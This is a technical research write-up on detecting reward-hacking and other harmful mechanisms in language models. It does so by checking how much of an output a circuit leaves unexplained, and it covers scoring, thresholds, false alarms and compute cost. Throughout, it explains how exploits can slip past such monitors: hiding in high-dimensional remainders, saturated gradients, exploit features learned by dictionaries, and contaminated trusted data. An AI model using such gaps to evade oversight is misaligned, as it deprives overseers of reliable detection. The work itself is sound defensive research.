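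Random replacements can also miss harmful combinations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a method by Bushnaq and colleagues that divides a network's weights into small parts and marks some as unimportant on each input. Removing any combination of the unimportant parts is supposed to be harmless. But in a language model with 67 million parameters, an adversarial search of 320 steps found combinations that changed the output drastically. The experiment removed weights, not activations, so it is only indirect evidence about resampling a remainder, but it does show that parts that look irrelevant in most tests can have a large effect in a particular combination.

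The reverse test holds only the remainder fixed, as in the earlier reward example. Researchers keep u and v from the new answer and take t from trusted inputs, which again reveals the exploit.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did something similar by swapping parts of the activations that represent two concepts. They used directions chosen for their effect on the model's output to separate out a component that accounted for 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this component put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the experiment used proprietary models and has no known replication. Still, this result and the role of v in the example are both reasons not to use explained variance to measure how much behaviour a circuit explains.

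Holding the remainder fixed while replacing the explained part can miss an exploit that depends on both. Suppose v raises the reward only in answers about databases, which make up 10% of the trusted inputs, and the explained part encodes the topic. After the replacement, v adds its bonus of 3 in only a tenth of the runs, so the average is 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, which looks normal. Resampling only the remainder would still catch the exploit, because the explained part would keep the new answer's topic.

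Comparing the remainder with the remainders on trusted inputs takes less computation because it needs only one run and no patching. But in the example, comparing size alone flags the harmless answer, whose remainder is four times as large as usual, and passes the exploit. The malware request that Claude refused is a real case in which a large error did not indicate bad behaviour.

Direction is more informative, at least when there are only two unexplained numbers. The standard deviation of v on trusted inputs is about 0.04, so a value of 0.3 is more than 7 standard deviations from the average. In a real model, a deviation this large could go unnoticed among thousands of other numbers. Suppose the remainder has 3,000 independent, normally distributed numbers. If we measure each number's deviation in standard deviations, square it, and add up the results, the total averages 3,000 and typically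 varies by about 77. The exploit adds only about 54, so the overall distance looks ordinary even though one direction is very unusual.

The reward's gradient gives the effect of a small change in each number, so researchers can use it to look for the directions that affect the reward. In the example, the gradient gives u a weight of 0 and v a weight of 10, so the exploit scores 3 and the trusted inputs score between −0.5 and 0.5. These scores exactly match the effects on the reward because the reward is linear. In a real network, the gradient can be close to zero at the new input even if replacing the whole remainder would change the output a lot, for instance when a later component is already at its maximum.

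A better dictionary may learn a feature for exploits if they appear in its training data. The exploit is then no longer in the remainder, so all the tests on the remainder will look normal. Researchers therefore have to specify which features belong to the circuit and resample all the others together with the error.

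## How much unexplained loss can be tolerated?

The circuits described so far all leave some of the network's behaviour unexplained, even on ordinary inputs. Researchers usually measure how much a circuit explains by the percentage of loss it recovers, averaged over a dataset. No percentage guarantees that the circuit check will catch an unintended mechanism, because it depends on the choice of baseline and doesn't show how the errors are spread across inputs. Developers can set a better limit by working out how much unexplained output would be enough to hide a harmful mechanism.

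### The bracket checker

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small network that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. For example, "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and it is correct on 99.99% of random strings.

A balanced string must have as many opening as closing brackets, and the opening brackets must never outnumber the closing ones, counting from right to left. The basic hypothesis is that two heads output the result of the first test and whether the first bracket is an opening one, and another head outputs the result of the right-to-left test. The researchers then added claims about how the network computes each result.

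| Hypothesis | Loss after scrubbing | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which heads report the results | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the network counts | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus how it does the right-to-left test | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| *For comparison: a constant guess* | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| *For comparison: shuffled answers* | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

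The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, and the errors accumulate. The complete hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, close to the sum of 0.53 and 0.68.

The constant guess comes from a program that never looks at the string. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, it always gives a 26% probability of "balanced", and its loss is

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

On Redwood Research's scale, this program would recover 87% of the loss. The complete hypothesis recovers much less, and the 88% hypothesis recovers only about one standard error more than the program.

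One of the method's developers defended the result by pointing out that scrubbing leaves the network as confident as before, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, for example, the loss on that string is 6.9. The developer expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant guess once a simple rescaling made its outputs less confident. The accuracy figures fit this defence, since the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. A reader accepted that a loss worse than a constant guess's could be meaningful, but thought nobody else would care about such a result without a very extensive justification.

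Two further experiments show that a high percentage can be weak evidence for a hypothesis. In the first, the basic hypothesis left out the check on the first bracket and recovered 88%. The researchers knew from other evidence that something was missing, and adding the check raised the score to 93%. In the second, which used the hypothesis about counting, they replaced the output of the early head that supposedly does the counting with its output on a random string. This should have removed the information that the hypothesis treats as essential, but the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

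A nearly correct hypothesis can also get a poor score. The head that carries the result of the right-to-left test responds to a violation at any position, and the detailed hypothesis lets researchers draw the head's input at each position from a different string. If 1 in 50 of these draws wrongly signaled a violation, a balanced string of 40 brackets would look unbalanced with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. In one version of the experiment, the average loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61, although the hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss overall.

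### Induction heads

*Induction heads* help a language model continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text mentions "Dursley" and later stops after "Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "Durs" and copies what came after it. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests explanations of two such heads in a two-layer model.

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at each position it can attend to. It attends where the query and key match and copies information, called the value, from there. In the simplest account of induction, the query and value depend only on the token at their own position, while the key depends only on the token just before its position. The researchers tested these claims separately and together, then revised them four times.

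| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of these heads for queries, and restores the earlier keys | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

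The researchers preferred the last hypothesis because it makes more specific claims than the one that recovered 91%. They had noticed that three heads mainly attend to copies of the current token. Attending to a copy gives the same output as attending to the token itself, so the researchers could treat these heads as attending only to the current token.

In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the simplest account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36, and the measured value is 0.35. If the same pattern held for ten claims that each recovered 97%, the whole hypothesis would recover about 74%. A fixed pass mark would therefore favour vague hypotheses over detailed ones.

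The two experiments also use different scales. For the induction heads, 0% is the loss of 0.213 when both heads receive activations from another text, and 100% is the intact model's loss of 0.160. The simplest account recovers only 35% of this gap but leaves 0.034 nats unexplained. The bracket hypothesis that recovers 88% leaves 0.53 nats unexplained, about 15 times as much.

A developer of causal scrubbing at Redwood Research later regretted thinking he knew how to interpret these scores, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been sympathetic to the view that an explanation scoring 95% was basically correct. He proposed using the scores to search for explanations, but judging those explanations by whether they help with another task, such as distinguishing the mechanisms a model uses.

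### Comparing the loss with a less-trained model

Researchers can also express unexplained loss as lost training, by finding the point in training at which the model's loss equaled the scrubbed loss. Suppose a language model's loss was 2.10 a tenth of the way through training and 2.00 at the end. If scrubbing raises the loss to 2.10, the explained part of the model performs only as well as the full model did at that earlier point, so an increase of only 0.10 cancels the improvement from the last nine-tenths of training.

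This comparison avoids a baseline that is too easy to beat. But it still uses average loss, which might be the same for both models even if the early model is slightly worse at everything and the scrubbed model is excellent on most inputs and useless on a few.

### Testing whether a circuit and a model are equivalent

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* asks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other. For each example, Shi and colleagues subtract the model's score from the circuit's score and call the difference Δ. The circuit counts as equivalent if

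|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. The value used was 0.1, which allows the circuit to do better than the full model on between 40% and 60% of examples. All four circuits discovered in trained models failed this test. Two circuits built into artificial models behaved largely as expected on the full set of tests.

The test depends only on whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each example, so it can reject a harmless difference and accept a large one. A circuit fails if it always scores 0.001 below the model, but passes if it scores 5 points too high on half of the examples and 5 points too low on the rest. The circuit that passes would be useless for checking a single input.

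A circuit can also pass because there are too few examples, since the test assumes equivalence until the data contradict it. With 20 examples and a 5% significance level, a circuit that outperforms the model on only 4 of them still passes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference.

Researchers also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, to see whether its faithfulness could be due to chance. The name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is strong evidence that the circuit contains important connections. But a random circuit usually lacks at least one essential connection, so a circuit can easily be more faithful than random ones and still omit a mechanism that matters on rare inputs.

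### Surprise accounting

An explanation can recover more loss simply by becoming longer. In the extreme case, it could list the network's output on every input. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, takes the length into account by measuring both the explanation and what remains unexplained in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

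The surprise of the explanation counts how many things had to work out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance. ARC illustrates this with a logical circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final OR gate combines their results. The output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs.

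| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss and takes one bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three-quarters of the time, so knowing that the output comes from an OR gate reduces this to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of "true" to 0.78125. Once the explanation also includes the remaining AND and OR gates, it shows that one half always computes the opposite of the other, so one of them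 must be true and nothing remains to be explained.

The pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but it was a necessary step towards the complete explanation. Researchers who stopped as soon as a new claim barely lowered the total would have missed that explanation. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, even a table of memorised facts is an acceptable explanation if no alternative has a lower total.

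The bit counts depend on the alternatives considered. Noticing the final OR gate takes one bit because ARC considers only AND and OR gates. If any of the 16 possible gates with two inputs could have been there, it would take four bits. Researchers have no settled rule for choosing the alternatives in this example, let alone in a neural network.

The same accounting could apply to a language model's loss, since one nat is about 1.44 bits. The rare mechanism described earlier lowers the average loss by 0.0001 nats. Over 100,000 inputs, explaining it would save about 14 bits, probably fewer than it would take to describe the mechanism. Over 10 million inputs, explaining it would save about 1,440 bits, so the mechanism might be worth including. But a mechanism can cause a suspicious output even if it isn't worth describing in an explanation of the whole dataset.

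ARC has since changed its approach. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, it now aims to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does, and to guarantee that accuracy. ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to the network, then use that structure to improve the predictions. Sampling is a useful standard for averages, but it easily misses rare mechanisms, so a method that only matches its accuracy could miss them too.

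### Leaving out every reason that might be bad

Christiano's proposal for ARC derives the tolerance from ε, the upper limit on the bad mechanisms' share of the effect on trusted inputs. Developers may not know which mechanisms are bad, but any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect could be the complete set of good ones, so ARC calls it "plausibly good".

For a new input, developers look for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the effect. If that set fails to explain the effect, they treat the output as suspicious. They need only show that they cannot rule out a bad mechanism, not prove that one was responsible.

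Suppose the diamond can appear safe for four reasons, and only one of them operates on any given input. They account for 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted inputs. With ε = 0.01, a plausibly good set must cover at least 99% of the trusted inputs, so it can leave out only the rarest reason. The check flags a new input if that reason is responsible, which is the case for 0.5% of trusted inputs. It also flags any input where the diamond appears safe for a new reason, because no plausibly good set includes that reason.

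With ε = 0.10, a set can leave out the two smallest reasons, and the check flags 10% of trusted inputs. In general, it flags an input if the responsible reason has a share of ε or less.

| ε | Shares of the reasons that trigger a flag | Trusted inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | None | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.095, 0.005 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 0.30, 0.095, 0.005 | 40% |

If the reason with a share of 0.005 is camera tampering, setting ε to 0.004 lets every such case pass. ARC therefore recommends setting ε above the combined probability of all the bad reasons. A higher value is safer but causes more false alarms, and the share of flagged inputs can exceed ε. With ε = 0.30, a plausibly good set can leave out the reason with a share of 0.30 or both smaller ones, but not all three. The check flags all three because it uses the least favourable set for each input separately.

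In an extreme example from ARC, ε is one in a billion and the diamond normally appears safe because of a billion equally important factors, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. Each factor has a share of exactly ε, so a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them. The check would then flag every input, even though all the factors are harmless. ARC suggests making ε smaller, or asking the AI for plans whose reasons occur in proportions closer to normal. It considers such false alarms mild and manageable.

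The method also needs limits on how developers can divide an explanation. ARC wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum, and warns against anything like a classifier that can label individual cases as good or bad at will. Without these limits, someone could take a set of reasons and add an exception for one input. The set would still explain almost everything on the trusted inputs, but it would not explain that input. Since this works for any input, the check would flag every input.

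Even a reasonable division can cause this problem if it is too fine. If researchers split the reason with a share of 0.60 into 100 equal parts, each part has a share of 0.006. With ε = 0.01, the check then flags 60.5% of trusted inputs instead of 0.5%, although the network has not changed. This matters in practice for explanations that use millions of features.

In a real network, several mechanisms may contribute to one output. Suppose a new answer earns 3 points of reward, of which 2.1 come from common mechanisms and 0.9 from one with a share of 0.005. With ε = 0.01, the least favourable plausibly good set omits that last mechanism, so it explains 70% of the reward and leaves 0.9 points unexplained. In a circuit check, researchers could approximate this by testing several smaller circuits that each explain at least 1 − ε of the effect on trusted inputs, then taking the largest amount of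 output that any of them leaves unexplained. They can't just require 99% loss recovered, because that percentage depends on the baseline and doesn't measure the share of the effect due to good mechanisms. They would still need to decide whether 0.9 unexplained points is enough to raise an alarm.

### False alarms when bad outputs are rare

Suppose developers check a million outputs, of which 100 are bad. The check detects 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flagged outputs are bad, and the check misses the other 10 bad outputs. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flagged outputs takes about 1,680 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

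If b is the share of outputs that are bad, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)a)

When bad outputs are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false alarm rate. If 100 in a million outputs are bad, raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only 10 correct alarms. Keeping detection at 90% but lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce false alarms from 9,999 to about 100, and almost half of all alarms would be correct.

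A second check on the flagged outputs can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. But two circuit checks on the same network may not be independent, because an unusual but harmless input can cause a false alarm in both.

The rates of 90% and 1% are only illustrative. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports detectors that separate normal from anomalous inputs well on some tasks but not all.

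### Setting the threshold

A circuit with more unexplained loss can be the better detector. Suppose two circuits explain the same network, and shuffling the answers raises the network's loss by 5 nats. With circuit A, scrubbing raises the loss by 0.4 to 0.6 nats on every trusted input, with an average of 0.5. Circuit B matches the network perfectly on 98% of trusted inputs, but scrubbing raises the loss by 5 nats on the other 2%, for an average of 0.1. Circuit A therefore recovers 90% of the loss and circuit B recovers 98%.

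If an exploit lowers the loss on a new input by 3 nats through a mechanism that both circuits omit, scrubbing with circuit A raises the loss by about 3.5 nats, far more than on any trusted input. Scrubbing with circuit B usually raises it by 3 nats, but the rise is larger than that on 2% of trusted inputs. To catch the exploit with circuit B, developers would have to accept about 20,000 false alarms per million outputs.

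A dataset percentage alone therefore cannot set a safe threshold. Developers need to know:

- the largest share of the effect on trusted inputs that could come from bad mechanisms, ε
- how widely the unexplained output varies on trusted inputs
- the smallest effect that would be harmful
- how many alarms people can review.

If the unexplained output on ordinary inputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a harmful mechanism adds h to it, the check detects the mechanism at the desired rate when

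h ≥ (z_a + z_d) × σ

Here z_a is the number of standard deviations between the average and the alarm threshold, and z_d is the extra margin needed for the chosen detection rate (1.28 for 90% detection). The last column of the table gives the largest acceptable σ if the smallest harmful effect is 3 points of reward.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million ordinary outputs | Smallest effect detected 90% of the time | Largest acceptable σ |
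|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.61σ | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.37σ | 0.69 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5.00σ | 0.60 |

Developers who can review about 1,000 false alarms per million outputs would need a circuit whose unexplained output has a standard deviation of at most 0.69. The average unexplained output does not matter, because they can subtract it. Extreme scores are often more common than a normal distribution predicts, so developers should set the threshold using actual trusted scores. They need at least 9,999 trusted scores to measure a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

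Bad cases among the trusted inputs can raise this threshold. Suppose 0.5% of the trusted inputs are exploits and have the highest scores. If developers set the threshold to flag the top 0.1% of trusted scores, it falls among the exploits' scores, and the check would catch only about a fifth of new exploits of the same kind. A threshold at the top 1% would catch nearly all of them, but would also raise about 5,000 false alarms per million ordinary outputs. To reduce the number of alarms safely, developers first have to inspect the highest-scoring trusted inputs and remove any exploits they find.

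## What does the check cost?

Researchers find a circuit and calibrate the score once, then run the check on each output. Finding a circuit in a small language model takes between a few seconds and several hours on one graphics processor (GPU), depending on the method. A check with 25 source inputs needs at least 25 extra runs of the network for each new input.

### Testing connections one at a time

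*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, the search method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. ACDC works backwards from the output and runs the network once for each connection it tests. If replacing a connection barely changes the output, that connection stays replaced for the rest of the search, so each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

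The number of connections grows quickly because each attention head can read from every component in earlier layers. It also has three separate inputs, for its query, key and value. In a model with L layers of H heads each, this gives roughly

connections ≈ 1.5 × (L × H)²

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the formula gives about 31,000 connections. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports 32,491 for GPT-2 small and 386,713 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 512 heads. Counted the same way, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, has about 1.6 million.

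Conmy and colleagues shortened one search by treating each head as having a single input. The search took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU, using 50 prompts for the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small. Larger searches, which kept more than 10% of the connections, sometimes took several hours. Speed also depends on the software. When Miller and colleagues ran ACDC on a tiny two-layer model, their own program was much faster than the official one, and its running time did not depend on how many connections the circuit kept.

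### Estimating every connection at once

Attribution patching replaces these separate tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to connections, which gave the method called EAP. They run the network forwards once on the original prompt and once on the altered one. A single backward pass then calculates the output's gradient for every activation. For every connection,

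estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) × gradient

With activations that consist of many numbers, the products are added up.

Attribution patching can misestimate an effect, as it does in the small network from the explanation of path patching. Replacing what f₀ sends to f₁ in that network lowered f₁'s input from 9 to 5 and the output by 56. Since f₁ squares its input, its slope at 9 is 18, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 4 × 18 = 72. This is too large because attribution patching assumes that the slope stays at 18, but the slope decreases as the input falls.

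The estimate is fast. *Discursive Circuits* (2025), a study of how language models relate one sentence to the next, used EAP on GPT-2 medium and found a circuit from 32 examples in about a minute on one GPU. Memory limited the experiment more than time did, so it processed one example at a time. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) calculates the importance of connections from the activations of an ordinary run, without patching. It took 5 seconds on the name-choosing task, compared with ACDC's 8 minutes, but it does not test what happens when a connection changes.

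The approximation can be poor. In a four-layer model that completes Python function descriptions, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. Even so, EAP's circuits were closer than ACDC's to the ones researchers had found by hand on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to remove most of the connections, then running ACDC on the rest. ACDC needs one run per connection, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, although they describe the growth as exponential.

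Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects. In GPT-2, one head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by attribution, so a search that kept only the top 20 by attribution would have missed it.

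The correction also accounts for how the slope changes, which requires one more backward pass. In the small network, it adds back 16 and gives exactly 56, because a square has no higher-order terms. On the name-choosing task in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 4%. On a task about facts, the same model's error fell only from 53% to 49%. In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error on the name-choosing task from 22% to 47%, because the activations changed too much for one step.

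The single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang estimate that averaging the gradient over several steps, separately for each head, would take about 25 GPU-days.

The largest model Zhang and Wang studied had 9 billion parameters, but they ranked its individual components and did not produce a full circuit. Rai and colleagues found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2026. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues traced single prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they first had to train transcoders for it. Haiku is a commercial model, and Anthropic has not published its size. Researchers may have found circuits in larger models, but the detailed comparisons of search methods come from much smaller ones.

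### Counting the runs in one check

A check with K source inputs needs one ordinary run on the new input, K runs to obtain the source activations, and K patched runs:

1 + K + K = 2K + 1

If researchers have stored the activations from all K sources, each new input takes only K + 1 runs. With 25 sources, that is 26 runs instead of 51. The size of the circuit does not change these numbers, because one patched run replaces everything outside the circuit at once.

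Patching usually slows a network down, as Conmy et al. and Syed et al. point out. In principle, though, a patched run could take less computation than an ordinary one, because components whose outgoing connections all lie outside the circuit contribute only stored activations, which the program does not have to calculate again.

The check also requires storing the activations from the source inputs. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers take up about 0.5 megabytes per token, at 2 bytes per number. A source input of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 5 gigabytes, and 25 such inputs take about 130 gigabytes. If researchers choose new sources to match each new input, they cannot reuse these activations and have to do 2K + 1 runs.

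Calibration uses the same procedure on trusted inputs. A false alarm rate of 0.01% requires 9,999 trusted scores, which take about 260,000 runs with 25 stored sources. Developers have to repeat these runs whenever they change the circuit or retrain the network.

### Why causal scrubbing costs more

Testing a plain circuit hypothesis combines only two inputs in each patched run, the new input and one source. Causal scrubbing may need many more, because each part of the calculation can require its own matching input. Testing Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about the bracket checker combined up to 51 inputs per run. Two heads needed four each, the head that carries the result of the right-to-left test needed 42 (one for every position in the sequence), and one more input supplied everything else.

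The number can grow exponentially with the depth of the hypothesis. Suppose each labelled component depends on three labelled components in the layer before, and each of these needs its own matching input. Every component also receives one random input for everything irrelevant to it. A hypothesis with d layers then combines

3^d + (3^d − 1)/2

inputs in a single scrubbed run. This is 13 for two layers, 121 for four and 9,841 for eight.

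These numbers depend on how many paths are important under the hypothesis, because causal scrubbing only has to follow those. The full network contains far more. At each layer of GPT-2 small, information can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 routes per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, through all 12 layers.

Researchers also have to find the matching inputs. If one trusted input in 1,000 has the required property, they must search about 1,000 candidates for each draw. The search takes little time if a program can check the property, but not if a person has to. One of the method's developers has since called causal scrubbing "moderately annoying" to implement, and listed this as one reason few researchers have built on it.

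### A budget for a long answer

Suppose a reward model with 8 billion parameters scores a coding assistant's 10,000-token answer. At two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, each run would take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.4 seconds on a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Assume also that patched runs are as fast as ordinary ones, every source input is as long as the answer, and researchers use 25 draws.

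| Procedure | Runs | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer without a check | 1 | 0.4 seconds |
| Check one circuit, stored sources | 26 | 10 seconds |
| Check one circuit, new sources | 51 | 20 seconds |
| Check five circuits of increasing size, stored sources | 126 | 50 seconds |
| Causal scrubbing with 51 inputs per draw | up to 1,276 | 8.5 minutes |
| Check 100 circuits for different behaviours, stored sources | 2,501 | 17 minutes |

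The figure for causal scrubbing is an upper limit, because many of the inputs need only part of a run and researchers can store some of the activations. For comparison, *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses patching to locate the effects of editing a model's knowledge, reports 154,345 patching measurements in 10.3 GPU-hours, or about 0.24 seconds each. The model and hardware differ from those assumed here.

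If researchers check the assistant itself instead of the reward model, a single patched run gives scrubbed probabilities for the whole answer, however long it is, because language models usually process each token using only the earlier ones. The check can also process all the tokens in parallel, whereas the assistant had to write them one after another. At 100 tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer takes 100 seconds to write, so a 10-second check adds a tenth to the wait. The total computation is still about 26 times as high. A long answer may also involve many behaviours that each need their own circuit, as in the last row of the table.

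### Keeping up with the model

ARC wants a detector that takes about as long to run as the model it monitors. ARC often studies a simplified case in which a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one almost always give the same answers. The detector should flag inputs on which their answers differ, without running the trusted model. This might be possible because the detector only has to be as capable as the fast model, which normally computes the right answer.

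A former ARC researcher doubted in 2025 that anyone could build such a detector by finding matching parts in the two models. For example, the fast model might be a strong chess network, and the trusted one an exhaustive search of possible continuations. They often choose the same move, but the network's activations may not correspond to any steps in the search. The same problem arises if the trusted model reasons at length in text or uses a search engine, while the fast one answers immediately.

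The circuit check avoids this problem because it compares the network with its own behaviour on trusted inputs. Even with a single stored source, it doubles the computation. It can come close to ARC's target only if most outputs don't get the full check.

### What cheaper checks lose

Developers could first screen every output with a cheap test, and run the full check only on those that look suspicious. If screening costs s runs per output and flags a share q, the average cost per output is

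1 + s + qK

With 25 stored sources, screening that takes two runs, and 2% of outputs flagged, each output takes an average of 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 runs instead of 26. But the full check can't catch an exploit that the screening misses. If screening catches 80% of exploits and the full check catches 90% of those, the two together catch 72%.

Researchers could use gradients for the screening. For each excluded connection that feeds into the circuit or directly into the output, they would multiply the gradient by the difference between the new activation and the average trusted one, then add up the results. The gradients should follow only the circuit's own connections, so that no route is counted twice. Because the estimate is linear, using the average activation gives the same result as averaging over any number of separate draws. The screening takes one backward pass, which is roughly the compute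 of two forward runs, whatever the value of K.

This estimate fails if the output has reached a limit. Suppose the reward from the earlier example, 3s + r, is capped at 3. An exploit that sets r to 5 without completing the task earns 3. A small change in r then leaves the reward at 3, so the gradient is zero and the screening finds nothing unexplained. The full check replaces r with trusted values and lowers the average reward to 0. Zhang and Wang's correction would not help, because the slope does not change near that point either. More generally, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that linear estimates can miss important interactions between components.

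When the correction helps, researchers can save computation by applying it selectively. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the original estimate and correct only the components with a high ratio. On the name-choosing task in GPT-2, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

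Using fewer source inputs reduces the compute needed almost in proportion, but makes the score noisier and more sensitive to a single odd source. Developers could draw four source inputs first and continue to 25 only if the score is close to the threshold. They would have to calibrate this whole procedure on trusted inputs, because stopping early changes how often ordinary outputs cross the threshold.

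Because few outputs remain suspicious, researchers could have enough compute to search for a new circuit for each one. To do this for a single question, Wu and Barez write nine paraphrases, find a circuit for the original and each paraphrase, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's answer to the original. With 20 gradient steps per version, this takes about 200 forward and backward passes. On multiple-choice questions, circuits with 1.3% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's connections recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on average. Such a circuit can help researchers see which connections produced a suspicious output, but it cannot replace the original hypothesis in the check, because researchers chose it to fit that output.

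## How well have such checks worked in experiments?

A web search found no study that ran full causal scrubbing, with a hypothesis fixed in advance, on individual anomalous or reward-hacking inputs. Redwood Research's experiments on induction heads and the bracket checker measured only average behaviour. In 2024, Erik Jenner and his collaborators still described methods inspired by causal scrubbing as natural candidates for anomaly detection. The evidence therefore comes from related methods, which differ from the circuit check in what is trusted, what counts as anomalous, or what is measured.

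### Predicting wrong answers from a known mechanism

The closest experiment keeps part of a model's activations from a new input and takes the rest from ordinary inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* to predict whether a model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had answered a question correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The hypothesis is that the model compares the price with each limit and answers yes if the price is within both.

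Their best method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Use interchange interventions on ordinary prompts to find the part of the activations that holds an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and store this part.
3. Run the model on K ordinary prompts and insert the stored part into each run.
4. Calculate how often the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

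Suppose the new prompt asks whether a $5 item costs between $3 and $8. The price is above the lower limit, so the stored result should be "yes". One of the ordinary prompts asks whether a $2 item costs between $4 and $9, and the model normally answers no because $2 is too low. If the stored "yes" replaces the result of that lower-limit comparison, the model should answer yes, because $2 is also below $9. If the model gives the expected answer on most of the K prompts, the method predicts that it answered the new prompt correctly.

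The trusted inputs were ordinary prompts, and the anomalies were wrong answers. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. They then changed details that should not matter. For example, replacing dollar signs with lira signs lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The table gives the AUROC before and after this change.

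| Method | Dollar prices | Lira prices |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier on activations at the last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Classifier on the part found in step 1 | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

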